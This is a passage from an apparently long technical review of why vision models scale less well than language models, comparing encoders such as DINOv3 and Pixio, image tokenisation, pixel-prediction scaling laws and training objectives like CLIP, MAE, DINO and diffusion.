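4. Join the features from the four tiles into one map of 32 × 32 positions, then average neighbouring positions to shrink it to 16 × 16, the size of the map from the original image.
5. Join the two maps, so that each position has 1,536 numbers instead of 768.

The enlarged copy contains no information that the original lacks, which keeps the comparison with larger models fair. Computation rises about fivefold because the network runs five times, but the number of parameters stays the same. Adding a third scale, 672 × 672, raises computation further.

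Shi and colleagues compared running a small model at several image scales with using a larger model. They tested three families of encoder on ImageNet classification, segmentation and depth estimation. In six of the nine combinations, the smallest model run at several scales did better than larger models that used similar computation. In two more, they had to start from the next size up to match the largest model. The method failed only with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, on ImageNet. It helped most with segmentation and depth, where fine detail matters. When a robot arm had to pick up a cube, the method raised the success rate by about 19 percentage points, while a larger encoder raised it by 6. The test had only 16 cube positions, so these gains amount to three extra successes with the method and one with the larger encoder.

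Larger models kept an advantage on two kinds of photographs: rare cases, such as a flute or a television in the form of a sculpture, and ambiguous cases, such as a bottle that could hold lotion or soap. Only the advantage on rare cases is evidence of better generalisation, because on ambiguous cases a large model may have memorised which label the dataset uses.

To find out whether small models lack something that large ones have, the team tried to rebuild a larger model's features from those of the small multi-scale model with a single linear formula. They compared the result with how well an even larger model could rebuild the same features, because some features are accidents of random initialisation that no model could reproduce. On unseen images, the small model recovered 96 to 100 percent as much as the even larger model in three of four tests and 86 percent as much in the fourth. An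 average over ordinary photographs is not very sensitive to rare cases such as sculptures of flutes, so this result is consistent with large models having a real advantage on them.

Some of that advantage may come from training rather than size. A base model that used several image scales only after pretraining reached 81.1 percent on ImageNet, compared with 81.6 percent for a model one size larger. When pretraining also used several scales, the base model reached 82.4 percent.

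### Does vision need fewer parameters?

These results support the view that vision needs fewer parameters than language. In 2023, an informal comparison of AI models with the brain led to a similar conclusion. The first version of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, has only 890 million parameters, yet it produces images more detailed than most people can picture in their minds. A rough estimate for the human visual cortex is the equivalent of 100 billion parameters or more. Language models, by contrast, seemed to need about as many parameters as the brain's language areas before they approached human ability.

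There are good objections to this comparison. The visual cortex quickly interprets moving scenes from two eyes, while an image generator does something the brain was hardly ever trained to do. The parameter counts also measure different things, because a neural network can apply one edge detector to every part of an image, while the brain needs a separate copy for each part of the visual field. Stable Diffusion also runs its network many times to make one picture, so its parameter count understates the computation involved. Generators have also grown, as the compute used for Movie Gen Video shows.

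The objection about copies does give a reason to expect vision to need fewer parameters. Edges, corners and surfaces look much the same everywhere, so a modest number of parameters can describe them all. Much of what a language model stores is separate facts, such as names and dates, and one fact rarely helps with another. This would explain why small networks do well at finding edges and judging surfaces. It gives less reason to expect them to recognise thousands of rare species or unusual objects, and larger vision models kept their lead on rare cases.

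More recent evidence from brain recordings is inconclusive. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) measured how well the features of vision models predict recorded brain activity. Predictions improved with scale and then levelled off, sooner for parameters than for data or compute. But the plateau was lower for EEG and similar recordings made outside the skull than for brain scans or implanted electrodes, so the limits of the measurements may explain part of it.

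Distillation, in which a small model learns to copy the outputs of a large one, gives a more direct test. ViT-L/16, with about 300 million parameters, reached 88.5 percent on ImageNet after ordinary pretraining on Google's labelled images, and 89.6 percent when it also learned to copy ViT-22B. A network of that size can therefore represent nearly everything needed to do well on ImageNet, but it did not learn all of it without a larger teacher, so large vision models may be needed more for learning than for use.

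### Or are the tests too easy?

Alternatively, image models may still be improving with scale while the usual tests no longer measure the improvement. Zhai and colleagues already suspected that this was true of ImageNet. ViT-G has three times as many parameters as the earlier ViT-H, but on a relabelled version of ImageNet, which allows more than one correct answer per picture, accuracy rose only from 90.72 to 90.81 percent. ViT-22B later reached 90.94. Wrong labels in the original test therefore cannot fully explain the small gains. Either the new labels also contain mistakes, or scale does not help with the photographs that models still get wrong.

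Newer models allow a better comparison. The reference point in 2026 for models that learn from images alone is DINOv3, a 7-billion-parameter encoder from Meta. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained it without labels or captions, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier to its outputs using ImageNet. They tested the classifier on ImageNet and ObjectNet and compared the results with those of other encoders.

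| Encoder | Parameters | Learned from | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B (2023)* | 22 billion | labelled images | 89.5% | 74.3% |
| EVA-CLIP-18B (2024) | 18 billion | images and captions | 87.9% | 71.9% |
| Perception Encoder (2025) | 1.9 billion | images and captions | 89.3% | 80.2% |
| SigLIP 2 (2025) | about 1 billion | images and captions | 89.1% | 78.6% |
| DINOv2 (2023) | about 1 billion | images alone | 87.3% | 66.4% |
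| Web-DINO (2025) | 7 billion | images alone | 85.9% | 69.7% |
| DINOv3 (2025) | 7 billion | images alone | 88.4% | 79.0% |

*Tested with a slightly different procedure.

All seven fall within 4 points of each other on ImageNet, while the spread on ObjectNet is nearly 14 points. From DINOv2 to DINOv3, the gain was 1.1 points on ImageNet and 12.6 on ObjectNet. ImageNet scores therefore greatly understate progress, and they also miss large gains on other tasks. For example, the score for following an object through a video rose from 76.6 to 83.3, and the score for matching modern street views to archive photographs of the same places rose from 48.9 to 56.5.

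The same table is evidence against the idea that the hidden progress comes from size. EVA-CLIP has about 18 times as many parameters as SigLIP 2 and does worse on both tests. Web-DINO has as many parameters as DINOv3 but scores 9 points lower on ObjectNet, even though models of its kind kept improving up to 7 billion parameters on other tests. To build DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues enlarged DINOv2, but they also chose the training images more carefully and fixed a fault that had damaged pixel-level features in long training runs of larger models. Their smaller ViT-L, trained to copy the 7-billion-parameter model, performs close to it on many tasks.

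Larger input images also improve results. DINOv3's score on ADE20K, a standard segmentation test, rises from about 56 to 58 when the images grow from 512 to 1,536 pixels across, with no added parameters.

ImageNet scores stopped rising because they had reached the benchmark's ceiling, and results on harder tests show that better image models were still possible. But among current encoders, the data and the training method seem to explain more of the differences than the number of parameters does. ViT-22B is still the best evidence from comparisons where little besides size changes, and it shows modest gains on several harder tasks.

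Specialised uses in 2026 also gave mixed results. *Data-Efficient Surgical Phase Segmentation in Small-Incision Cataract Surgery* (2026) used frozen DINOv3 encoders to identify which stage of an operation a video shows, and accuracy rose steadily from ViT-B through ViT-L to the 7-billion-parameter model. The paper cautions that these versions also differ in how much pretraining they had. In *Rapidly deploying on-device eye tracking by distilling visual foundation models* (2026), the largest DINOv3 version tested, with 840 million parameters, was again the best of its family at judging where a person is looking. But with only a linear layer trained on top, it did worse than a 256,000-parameter model trained on the task itself with synthetic data.

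## Does the gap come from the input or the architecture?

Part of the gap comes from the input. A pixel gives a model much less information than a word does, so learning from raw pixels takes far more data and computation than learning from text. Image models avoid most of this by grouping pixels into patches or learned codes, but nobody has found a unit for images that works as well as words do for text. Architecture explains much less of the gap. Vision models adopted the transformer about three years after language models did, but most of today's gap in training compute opened up after the switch.

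### Why a pixel carries less meaning than a word

The word "cat" implies an animal with fur and whiskers that meows, while a single grey pixel could belong to a cat, a car or the sky. Most pixels are also nearly the same colour as their neighbours, so a model can predict much of an image by repeating the last colour with a small change, which teaches it little about cats. Unexpected changes in colour often come from camera noise or fine texture that no model could predict.

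In the white paper by Kataoka and colleagues, Zhuang Liu traces the difference to where text comes from. Liu describes language as a compressed form of human experience, because people have already looked at the world, decided what mattered and put it into words. Language also has shared units, from words up to phrases, sentences and documents. A few lines of text can summarise what happened in a room. A video of the same events also contains the lighting, the geometry and many irrelevant details, and a vision model has to learn what to keep.

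Vision researchers have never agreed on units comparable to words. Liu considers pixels too low-level and calls patches "engineering conveniences". People seem to see scenes, objects, parts and relations, but there is no standard way to divide an image into these. The boxes and masks that detection and segmentation produce are useful, but much less flexible than a word or a sentence. The right unit also depends on the task, since counting the leaves on a tree takes finer units than noticing the tree.

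This reasoning leads Liu to guess that some visual abilities may need 1,000 to 10,000 times the effective compute of language pretraining, though Liu gives no calculation for the figures. Liu suspects that at that scale good visual units would emerge inside the model without anyone designing them.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much there is to learn in different kinds of data. They divide the information in a dataset into a part that a model with limited compute can learn, which they call epiplexity, and a part that looks random to it. A simple estimate of epiplexity is the area between the model's loss curve during training and its final loss. This area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for a trivial pattern, because the loss falls at once. It is larger for richly structured data, where the loss keeps falling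 for a long time.

Finzi and colleagues applied a more careful version of this to web text, chess games and small images, using models of up to 160 million parameters. Text had the most learnable information and images the least, although images contained the most information in total. More than 99 percent of the image information was random to these models, mostly the exact values of pixels. The learnable share was tiny for text and chess too, so the ranking is more informative than the 99 percent figure. Text also came first when they used published scaling laws to estimate the result for a trillion tokens and 10²⁵ FLOP. They caution that a model can learn a lot of structure that is useless for a particular task.

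An older estimate, from *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, is that a 32 × 32 pixel image gives a model about as much information about its caption as two to three words of the caption would. OpenAI researchers trained models on images with captions and found that seeing the image lowered the loss on the whole caption by about 8 nats (the unit of a loss based on natural logarithms), while the average loss per caption word was about 3.4 nats. The images were tiny, the models had at most about a billion parameters, and many web captions have little to do with their images, so a better model with larger images would get more out of them.

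### What patches and image tokens gain and lose

A 1,024 × 1,024 photograph has 1,048,576 pixels. If each pixel were a token, the photograph would be as long as 4.8 million characters of English, about 1.5 times the length of *War and Peace*. If each token is instead a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, the photograph has 64 rows of 64 patches, or 4,096 tokens, about as many as a 3,000-word article.

Patches reduce the computation needed for large images, but they follow a fixed grid, so their boundaries often cut through objects. The model also compares whole patches, so it has to recover any smaller detail from the single vector that describes each patch. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the first layer of their vision transformer had learned simple patterns for describing the fine structure inside a patch.

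Patches also have no fixed vocabulary like a language model's list of tokens. With 256 levels for each colour value, the number of possible 16 × 16 patches has about 1,850 digits. A model can easily take patches as input, but it can't predict the next patch the way a language model predicts the next word.

Learned image tokenisers provide a vocabulary for images. In a VQ-VAE, an encoder network turns the image into a grid of vectors and replaces each one with the nearest entry in a codebook, a list of a few thousand learned vectors. A decoder network rebuilds the image from the chosen entries, and training makes the rebuilt image resemble the original. The OpenAI researchers used a tokeniser that turned a 64 × 64 image into 256 codes from a list of 4,096. The raw image takes up 12,288 bytes and the codes 384, a 32-fold reduction.

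The drawback of tokenising images is that it discards information. The OpenAI fits estimate the unpredictable information at 6,806 nats for a raw 32 × 32 image and 1,047 for a 64 × 64 image encoded as 256 codes, less than a sixth as much despite four times as many pixels. Much of the difference was presumably noise, and losing noise helps. Finzi and colleagues found that this kind of encoding considerably increased the learnable information in images. But small print or a distant face can disappear along with the noise. Developers usually train the tokeniser first and then freeze it, so a larger model trained on its codes cannot recover the lost detail.

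Models that predict learned codes also follow power laws. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) describes twelve models, with 18 million to 2 billion parameters, that generate an image as a series of increasingly detailed versions. The loss on the most detailed version fell as a power of training compute with an exponent of 0.13. The error rate in predicting codes, averaged over all versions, fell with an exponent of only 0.011, so ten times the compute removed about 2.5 percent of the mistakes. Several codes often look almost equally good in the same place, which may be why the exact one is hard to predict.

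### Early models that predicted pixels

In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (2020), Chen, Radford and colleagues trained a model with the same design as OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to predict images one pixel at a time, without building in the fact that images are two-dimensional. A standard image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each would have needed an attention calculation tens of thousands of times larger than in a language model. They therefore shrank the images to between 32 and 64 pixels across and reduced the colours to a palette of 512, so that each pixel needed one token instead of three.

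Chen and colleagues tested what the models had learned by freezing them and fitting a linear classifier to their features. On 32 × 32 images, ImageNet accuracy was 41.9 percent with 76 million parameters, 54.5 percent with 455 million and 60.3 percent with 1.4 billion. A model with 6.8 billion parameters and 64 × 64 images reached 72.0 percent. This was a striking result for a model pretrained without labels, but SimCLR, a method designed for images, reached 76.5 percent with 375 million parameters. The best features came from the middle of the network. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first half builds an overall picture of the image and the second half uses it to predict the next pixel.

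The OpenAI scaling study, published the same year, found that loss fell more slowly with model size on larger images. The exponent was 0.24 for images of 8 × 8 pixels, 0.22 for 16 × 16 and 0.13 for 32 × 32. On 8 × 8 images, models with about a billion parameters came close to the best possible prediction. On 32 × 32 images, the fitted law predicts a loss of 2.32 per token for a model of that size, including an error floor of 2.20. About 95 percent of the loss therefore comes from unpredictable detail, which agrees with what Finzi and colleagues found by a different method.

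The same study recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models, with much smaller increases in data. That advice came from a flawed method. Hoffmann and colleagues later corrected the method for language by training a separate model for each combination of model size and amount of data, but nobody had made the same correction for pixels.

### Google DeepMind's next-pixel study

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, did so at Google DeepMind. They trained transformers to predict images pixel by pixel, row by row, on a collection of 300 million photographs. Their equal-compute method works as follows:

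1. Choose a compute budget. For 32 × 32 images, there were five, from 1.6 × 10¹⁸ to 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.
2. For each budget, take one base model, with between 10 and 449 million parameters, and make six variants by doubling or halving its depth, its width or both.
3. Train all seven with the same total compute, so that the larger ones see fewer pixels.
4. Fit a curve to the seven results and find the model size at its best point.
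5. Fit a power law through the best points of the five budgets, which predicts the best model size and amount of data for any budget.

This took 35 training runs for each resolution, and 105 for the three resolutions they tested.

For 32 × 32 images, the best ratio of training data to model size was more than 400 pixels per parameter, compared with about 20 tokens per parameter for text. At 400 pixels per parameter, an image model with 77 million parameters should train on about 31 billion pixels, or 30 million images. A language model of the same size should train on about 1.5 billion tokens. The image model therefore needs about 20 times as much training compute, 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP against 7 × 10¹⁷. The difference shrinks slowly as compute budgets grow, and Yan and colleagues put it at between 10 and 20 times overall.

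Part of this difference depends on the size of the text token. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained 988 language models that divided English text into pieces of different lengths. The best balance was always about 60 bytes of text per parameter, whether a token held one byte or twelve. The usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter therefore holds only for tokenisers that produce tokens of the usual length. A language model that reads one byte at a time should be trained on about 60 tokens per parameter, and a model trained on pixels needs about seven times as many.

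The researchers also diluted English by inserting a meaningless byte between every two real ones, which raised the best ratio of training data to model size from 62 to 91 bytes per parameter. Text with less meaning per byte therefore needs more data per parameter too, and the high figure for pixels fits this pattern. Overly small units also increase the compute that text requires. In a separate set of runs, models that read single characters needed about six times as much compute to match the loss that models with a standard tokeniser reached with 10²⁰ FLOP.

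Yan and colleagues also tested whether the balance of model size and data that is best for predicting pixels is best for classifying and generating images. They measured classification by the ImageNet accuracy of a linear classifier on frozen features. For generation, they had the model fill in the bottom half of an image from the top half and compared the results with real images using the Fréchet distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ. Classification favoured larger models and generation favoured more data. They suggest that a model can learn to recognise a category from fairly few images, but must see many rare textures and arrangements to draw one convincingly.

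Resolution changed the balance as well. The table shows how to divide ten times the compute at each resolution, calculated from their fitted exponents.

| Image size | Classification: model size | Classification: images | Generation: model size | Generation: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 2.9 times | 3.5 times | 2.8 times | 3.5 times |
| 32 × 32 | 3.4 times | 3.0 times | 3.0 times | 3.3 times |
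| 64 × 64 | 4.6 times | 2.2 times | 3.7 times | 2.7 times |

On larger images, more of the extra compute should go into the model rather than into more images. A larger image contains more to learn, so each additional image matters less. Higher resolution also helped generation more than classification, which improved only slightly between 32 × 32 and 64 × 64.

The fits predicted new runs well at a budget of 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, five times the largest used in the fit. They predicted an accuracy of 46.39 percent and a Fréchet distance of 244, and the trained models reached 46.41 percent and 240.

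Yan and colleagues then extended the curves to 10²⁴ FLOP, where they predict about 80 percent accuracy on ImageNet:

| Image size | Predicted accuracy | Parameters | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 54.4% | 23 billion | 28.6 billion |
| 32 × 32 | 79.0% | 40 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 64 × 64 | 84.9% | 81 billion | 0.5 billion |

The last row needs less than twice the number of images in the training collection, so they conclude that compute would run short long before images did. For generation at the same resolution, the best model would be a quarter of the size and would see four times as many images, so one model cannot have the best balance of size and images for both tasks.

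The projection extends to about 3,000 times the compute of the largest training run, and it probably overestimates accuracy at the top end. At 64 × 64, every tenfold increase in compute adds 11.1 points. That line would reach 96 percent at 10²⁵ FLOP and pass 100 percent before 10²⁶, so it must flatten at some point. The classifiers in Zhai and colleagues' scaling study levelled off at about 90 percent. The next-pixel runs also used images no more than 64 pixels across, which is too small for a meaningful test of detection or segmentation.

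Methods designed for images reach similar accuracy with far less compute. MAE, which hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in, used 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. DINO, which trains a network to describe different crops of an image in the same way, used 2.1 × 10²⁰. Predicting pixels would need roughly 2,000 to 5,000 times as much. That ratio falls within Liu's range of 1,000 to 10,000, but Liu was comparing vision with language, not two ways of training an image model. The ratio also combines the effects of two differences, because MAE and DINO take patches as input and learn from other training signals. Most of the compute used to learn from pixels is avoidable, so it can't explain why models that use patches still trail language models.

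Yan and colleagues forecast that pixel-by-pixel modelling will become feasible within five years. The forecast assumes that their power laws hold far outside the tested range and that the compute behind the largest AI models keeps growing 4 to 5 times a year. Starting from 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compute growing at that rate would reach 10²⁴ in five to six years. But the largest companies passed that level years ago, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 500 times higher. They could train such a model now but have no reason to, because methods that need less compute already do better. DINOv3, for example, reaches 88.4 percent on ImageNet.

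Pixels may become more attractive for other uses. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) describes models that work out answers by drawing, one frame at a time, on tasks such as multiplication and mazes. The models had between 7.6 million and 458 million parameters, and the paper fits a power law to the share of frames with a mistake. But performance on two of the three visual tasks stopped improving at 33 million parameters, so the visual fit depends only on the third, curve tracing.

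### Convolutional networks and transformers

Until 2020, nearly all leading vision models were convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides the same small filters across the whole image, each covering a few neighbouring pixels at a time. This design assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Both are good assumptions about photographs, and a network that starts with them doesn't have to learn them from data.

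A vision transformer starts with much less built-in knowledge of image layout. Attention can connect any patch with any other from the first layer, and the vectors that mark each patch's position initially contain no information about which patches are neighbours. The network has to learn the layout from examples, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that it does. After training, neighbouring patches had similar position vectors, as did patches in the same row or column.

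A transformer needs a lot of data to learn how an image is laid out. In "An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words", transformers trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size, and the large transformer did worse than the small one. With 14 million images, the two transformers were about equal, and with 303 million, the large one was clearly better. A second experiment used subsets of the largest collection. A small transformer did much worse than a convolutional network of similar computational cost on 9 million images, but better on 90 million or more.

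With enough data, the transformers matched the convolutional networks using between a quarter and a half of the compute, averaged over five test datasets. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also built hybrids, which processed the image with a convolutional network before passing it to a transformer. These did slightly better than pure transformers when trained with little compute, but the advantage disappeared with more. The assumptions built into convolutional networks help when data or compute is scarce, but a large model can learn the same things from the images.

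Language researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues published the vision transformer in October 2020, five months after GPT-3. Vision may have lost some momentum in the delay, because companies had already seen what a large language model could do by then. But the vision transformer needed only two to four times less compute than convolutional networks to reach the same performance. Compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, so by that measure convolutional networks held vision back by less than a year.

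The timeline is also evidence against architecture as the main cause. In 2019, the largest vision model was a convolutional network and used almost as much compute as the largest language model. By early 2023, both fields used transformers, and the largest language model used about 100 times as much compute as the largest vision model. Vision transformers with billions of parameters gained much less from their size than language models did. Convolutional networks had also followed regular power laws in Hestness and colleagues' 2017 experiments, so vision did not need the transformer to start scaling.

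The transformer may still suit images less well than text. In the OpenAI scaling study, the best image models had a width about 5 times their number of layers, compared with about 100 times for language models. Developers can easily adjust these proportions, but the patch grid is harder to fix because it gives every part of an image the same number of tokens. A 1,024 × 1,024 image takes up 4,096 tokens whether it shows a blank wall or a page of small print. Liu would like models to process the important parts of an image in detail and the rest coarsely, but hopes they will learn to do this from more data and compute instead of having it designed in.

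## Does the gap come from the training objective?

Part of the gap comes from the training objective. Next-token prediction rewards a language model for learning almost anything that helps to predict a text, and no visual objective does this as efficiently. Some visual objectives let a model ignore most of the picture. In others, much of the loss comes from unpredictable details. Researchers have recently fixed several of these faults by changing the training task, and models trained on some visual objectives now improve steadily as they grow to several billion parameters.

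### Why next-token prediction suits scaling

For a larger model to be better, its training objective must leave it more to learn, and its data must contain progressively rarer and harder patterns that are not just noise. The network must also stay numerically stable as it grows. ViT-22B became stable only after its developers normalised some of its values. The optimiser must keep lowering the loss, and the hardware and software must cope with a very long training run. Vision and language models now share an architecture and often a developer, so the objective and the data are the most likely reasons that vision falls short.

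Next-token prediction is an unusually good objective for scaling. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The loss depends on the probability a language model gives to the whole text, so it reaches its lowest possible value only if the model gives every continuation its true probability. To do that, the model has to learn grammar, as well as the facts, arithmetic and reasoning that make one continuation likelier than another. Memorising passages and common word pairs also lowers the loss, but only up to a point, after which the model has to learn what these shortcuts miss.

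Text also gives a model more feedback per example than labelled images do. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each correct answer carries up to 15.6 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 50,000), and a page of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 answers in one pass through the network. A photograph with one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels gives a single answer of at most 10 bits.

Many language tasks are a form of next-token prediction. A model that correctly continues "The French word for cheese is" has translated a word, and one that adds a fitting verdict to a film review has judged its sentiment. The web contains many such passages, so models practise these tasks during pretraining even though nobody chose them as training tasks.

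Next-token prediction is not the best objective for everything. In the white paper by Kataoka and colleagues, Aditi Raghunathan of Carnegie Mellon University reports that diffusion and methods that predict several tokens together gave more varied and original solutions than next-token prediction did on small, controlled tests of creativity. A model can also lower its loss on web text by getting better at predicting gossip and advertising, which few developers care about.

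### Five ways to train an image model

| Objective | What goes in | What the model predicts | What it may ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label classification | an image | its category | anything that does not help to tell the categories apart |
| Caption matching (CLIP) | a batch of images and captions | which caption belongs to which image | any detail that it does not need to rule out the other captions |
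| Masked reconstruction (MAE) | about a quarter of an image's patches | the colours of the missing patches | nothing in principle |
| Self-distillation (DINO) | several crops of one image | how a second network describes a different crop | whatever the crops do not share |
| Diffusion | an image mixed with random noise, often with a caption | how to remove the noise | nothing in principle |

Classification is the training objective that leaves the most room for shortcuts. Robert Geirhos notes in the white paper that an ImageNet classifier can perform adequately by labelling any grey, leathery texture "elephant" and any picture with grass in it "cow". Once a model separates its training categories, its loss is close to zero and a larger model has little left to learn from the same labels. Adding categories only postpones this, since one label from the 30,000 categories in Google's JFT-3B collection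 still carries at most 15 bits.

CLIP is trained to match pictures with their captions. An image encoder turns each picture in a batch into a vector, a text encoder does the same for each caption, and the model scores every picture against every caption. The loss is low when each picture scores highest with its own caption and each caption with its own picture. If only one picture in the batch shows a dog, recognising a dog is enough to match it with "a brown dog asleep to the left of a red sofa". Learning about the colours, the sofa or the position would barely lower the loss. *SuperCLIP* (2025) attributes CLIP's trouble with actions, spatial relations and the states of objects to this. It adds a linear layer that trains the image encoder to predict targets taken from the caption's text.

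The training captions also contribute to the gap. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimate that only 0.1 percent of captions in the public LAION collection describe a spatial relation visible in the picture, while the word "black" appears in 3.2 percent. Neither more data nor more parameters brought CLIP models near human performance on spatial relations, counting, negation or the order of events. Models that write text instead of matching it to images also did badly, unless their training data deliberately included such descriptions. A better objective alone would therefore not have taught CLIP these skills.

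A masked autoencoder (MAE) removes about 75 percent of an image's patches and passes the rest through an encoder. A smaller network, the decoder, then predicts the missing colours, and the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true colours. When the missing content is unpredictable, such as the exact arrangement of gravel on a path, a blurry average gives the lowest expected loss, and the model learns nothing from the remaining error. The model can often fill in a patch that has visible neighbours just by copying them.

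*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) trained MAE encoders with 1 to 5 billion parameters on 2 billion web images and connected each to a language model. Average accuracy on visual question answering rose consistently with encoder size. The MAE encoders were especially good at reading text and charts, but worse than DINO encoders at other kinds of question.

Self-distillation has no labels, captions or pixel targets. In DINOv3, one training step works roughly as follows:

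1. Cut two large crops and eight small ones from the same image.
2. Show the large crops to a "teacher" network, which describes each one as a set of probabilities over about 256,000 learned categories.
3. Show all the crops to a "student" network, and train it to give the same description from a different crop.
4. Update the teacher by moving its parameters slightly towards the student's.

The model has to describe a small crop of a dog's ear the same way as a larger crop of the dog, so it learns to recognise dogs and can disregard what changes between crops. The student and teacher networks could also match perfectly by describing every image identically, so developers add a step that spreads the images over the categories. DINOv2 and DINOv3 also use a second loss, iBOT, which hides patches from the student and trains it to predict the teacher's description of each. The model itself produces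 these targets, so a falling loss is weaker evidence of learning than it is with text.

Diffusion training adds a random amount of noise to an image and trains the network to remove it. Recovering an unrecognisable image is close to impossible and cleaning an almost perfect one is trivial, so the model learns most from the noise levels in between. In *Abra*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained image generators with 60 million to 2 billion parameters. The loss followed a power law in compute, as it does for language models, but the best ratio was about 200 image tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for language models. A generator with 2 billion parameters should therefore train on about 400 billion tokens, or 390 million images of 512 × 512 pixels, which takes about ten times as much compute as training a language model of the same size. The loss is also noisy. For one model,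 its random variation between batches was four to seven times larger than the improvement over 10,000 steps.

### The signal-to-noise argument

The blog post *Why pure vision isn’t scaling* gives one explanation for the limits of both kinds of objective. It sets three requirements for an objective that scales. Each training step must provide enough signal relative to noise, the objective must require a lot of information in total, and that information must be broad enough for the model to learn general ideas.

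How noisy an objective is depends on the training method as well as the data. Plain prediction works well on text, which contains little noise, but badly on pixels, which contain a lot. Diffusion breaks image generation into many small denoising steps, and scales better on pixels than simpler methods that predict the whole image at once. Methods such as DINO reduce the noise by predicting learned descriptions instead of pixels. These descriptions tend to lose fine detail first, which leaves the model little reason to learn whatever would have helped to predict that detail. The author is unsure whether such methods can ever avoid this problem.

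The post reports no experiments, but *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) supports its claim about pixels with a mathematical analysis. According to the paper, reconstruction works well when the irrelevant features of the data are weak, because the important features are then the strongest and the model learns them first. When irrelevant features are strong, which the paper considers common in real data, predicting learned descriptions is more reliable.

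Pixio, an encoder from Meta that learns only by predicting missing pixels, is evidence against the claim. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025, *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*) started from MAE and made its training task harder by hiding blocks of patches instead of single ones, so the model could no longer fill the gaps by copying. They also deepened the decoder from 8 layers to 32. In the original MAE, the most useful features appeared around the 20th of the encoder's 32 blocks, probably because the later blocks were helping the weak decoder reconstruct the image. The team also gave the encoder several tokens, instead of one, to describe the whole image.

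To separate these changes from the effect of the data, Yang and colleagues trained both versions on the same 2 billion web images. Accuracy on ImageNet, measured by comparing each photograph with its nearest neighbours, rose from 37.9 to 59.5 percent. The segmentation score on ADE20K rose from 37.2 to 46.8. Pixio also did better than DINOv3 on several tests with a frozen encoder:

| Encoder | Parameters | Indoor depth error (metres) | Driving depth error (metres) | Segmentation (ADE20K) |
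|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 631 million | 0.465 | 2.740 | 37.6 |
| DINOv2 | 1,137 million | 0.355 | 2.424 | 51.5 |
| DINOv3 | 841 million | 0.320 | 2.386 | 52.3 |
| Pixio | 631 million | 0.268 | 2.210 | 53.6 |

Pixio also led on reconstructing 3D scenes and on a set of robot tasks. It trailed DINOv3 on ImageNet with a linear classifier, but a tenth of the images DINOv3 sees in training come from ImageNet, and Pixio's training data includes none of them. Pixel noise evidently doesn't prevent a model from learning useful features, and a well-designed task can teach it far more from the same images.

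It is less clear whether a better pixel objective also increases the benefit of model size. Increasing Pixio from about 1 billion to 5.4 billion parameters reduced the indoor depth error by less than 4 percent, and the segmentation score fell slightly, from 50.8 to 50.2. This comparison probably understates the benefit of size, because the smaller models were trained to copy the largest.

### How DINOv3 lost its local detail and recovered it

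The blog post's other claim, that predicting learned descriptions discards detail, fits what happened when Siméoni and colleagues trained DINOv3, a 7-billion-parameter model, for a million steps on batches of 4,096 images. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose throughout, but its segmentation score peaked after about 200,000 steps and then fell below its early level. DINOv2 had the same problem to a lesser extent. The problem affected models with more than about 300 million parameters, so it reduced the benefit of making them larger.

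Siméoni and colleagues found that the feature vectors for individual patches drifted towards the vector for the whole image. After 200,000 training steps, the patches most similar to a chosen patch formed a compact region around it, but after 600,000 steps many unrelated patches also looked similar to it. This did not harm classification, which needs one description of the whole image, but segmentation depends on the differences between patches. The training loss had an image-level part and a patch-level part, and the researchers concluded that the image-level part came to dominate in long runs.

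They repaired the damage with a method called Gram anchoring. It keeps a copy of the network from early in training, when the patch features were still good, and adds a penalty whenever the current network's pattern of similarities between patches departs from the copy's:

penalty = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

X_S holds the current network's patch vectors, one per row, each scaled to length 1. X_G holds the same for the early copy. Multiplying each matrix by its own transpose gives a table of the similarities between every pair of patches. An image of 256 × 256 pixels has 256 patches, so each table has 65,536 entries. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables. The vectors can still change without affecting the penalty, for example if they all rotate together.

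Siméoni and colleagues switched on the penalty only after a million training steps. Scores on dense tasks improved markedly within another 10,000 steps, while classification scores changed little. Copies of the model saved at step 100,000 or 200,000 worked about equally well, but a copy from step 1,000,000 made the results worse because it already had the fault. Giving the early copy images at twice the resolution, then shrinking its features to the normal size, added another 2 points on ADE20K.

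So the loss of local detail was at least partly reversible. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, show that the patch-level training loss, iBOT, has its own drawbacks, which change with model size. They trained vision transformers of four sizes on ImageNet, with and without iBOT. Adding it improved classification, segmentation and detection at every size. But in the two smaller models, it made patches harder to match with the same spot in another view of the image. In the two larger models, matching held up or improved, but colour and texture became harder to recover from the final layer with a linear formula. A more complex formula might still recover them, so this does not prove the information was gone.

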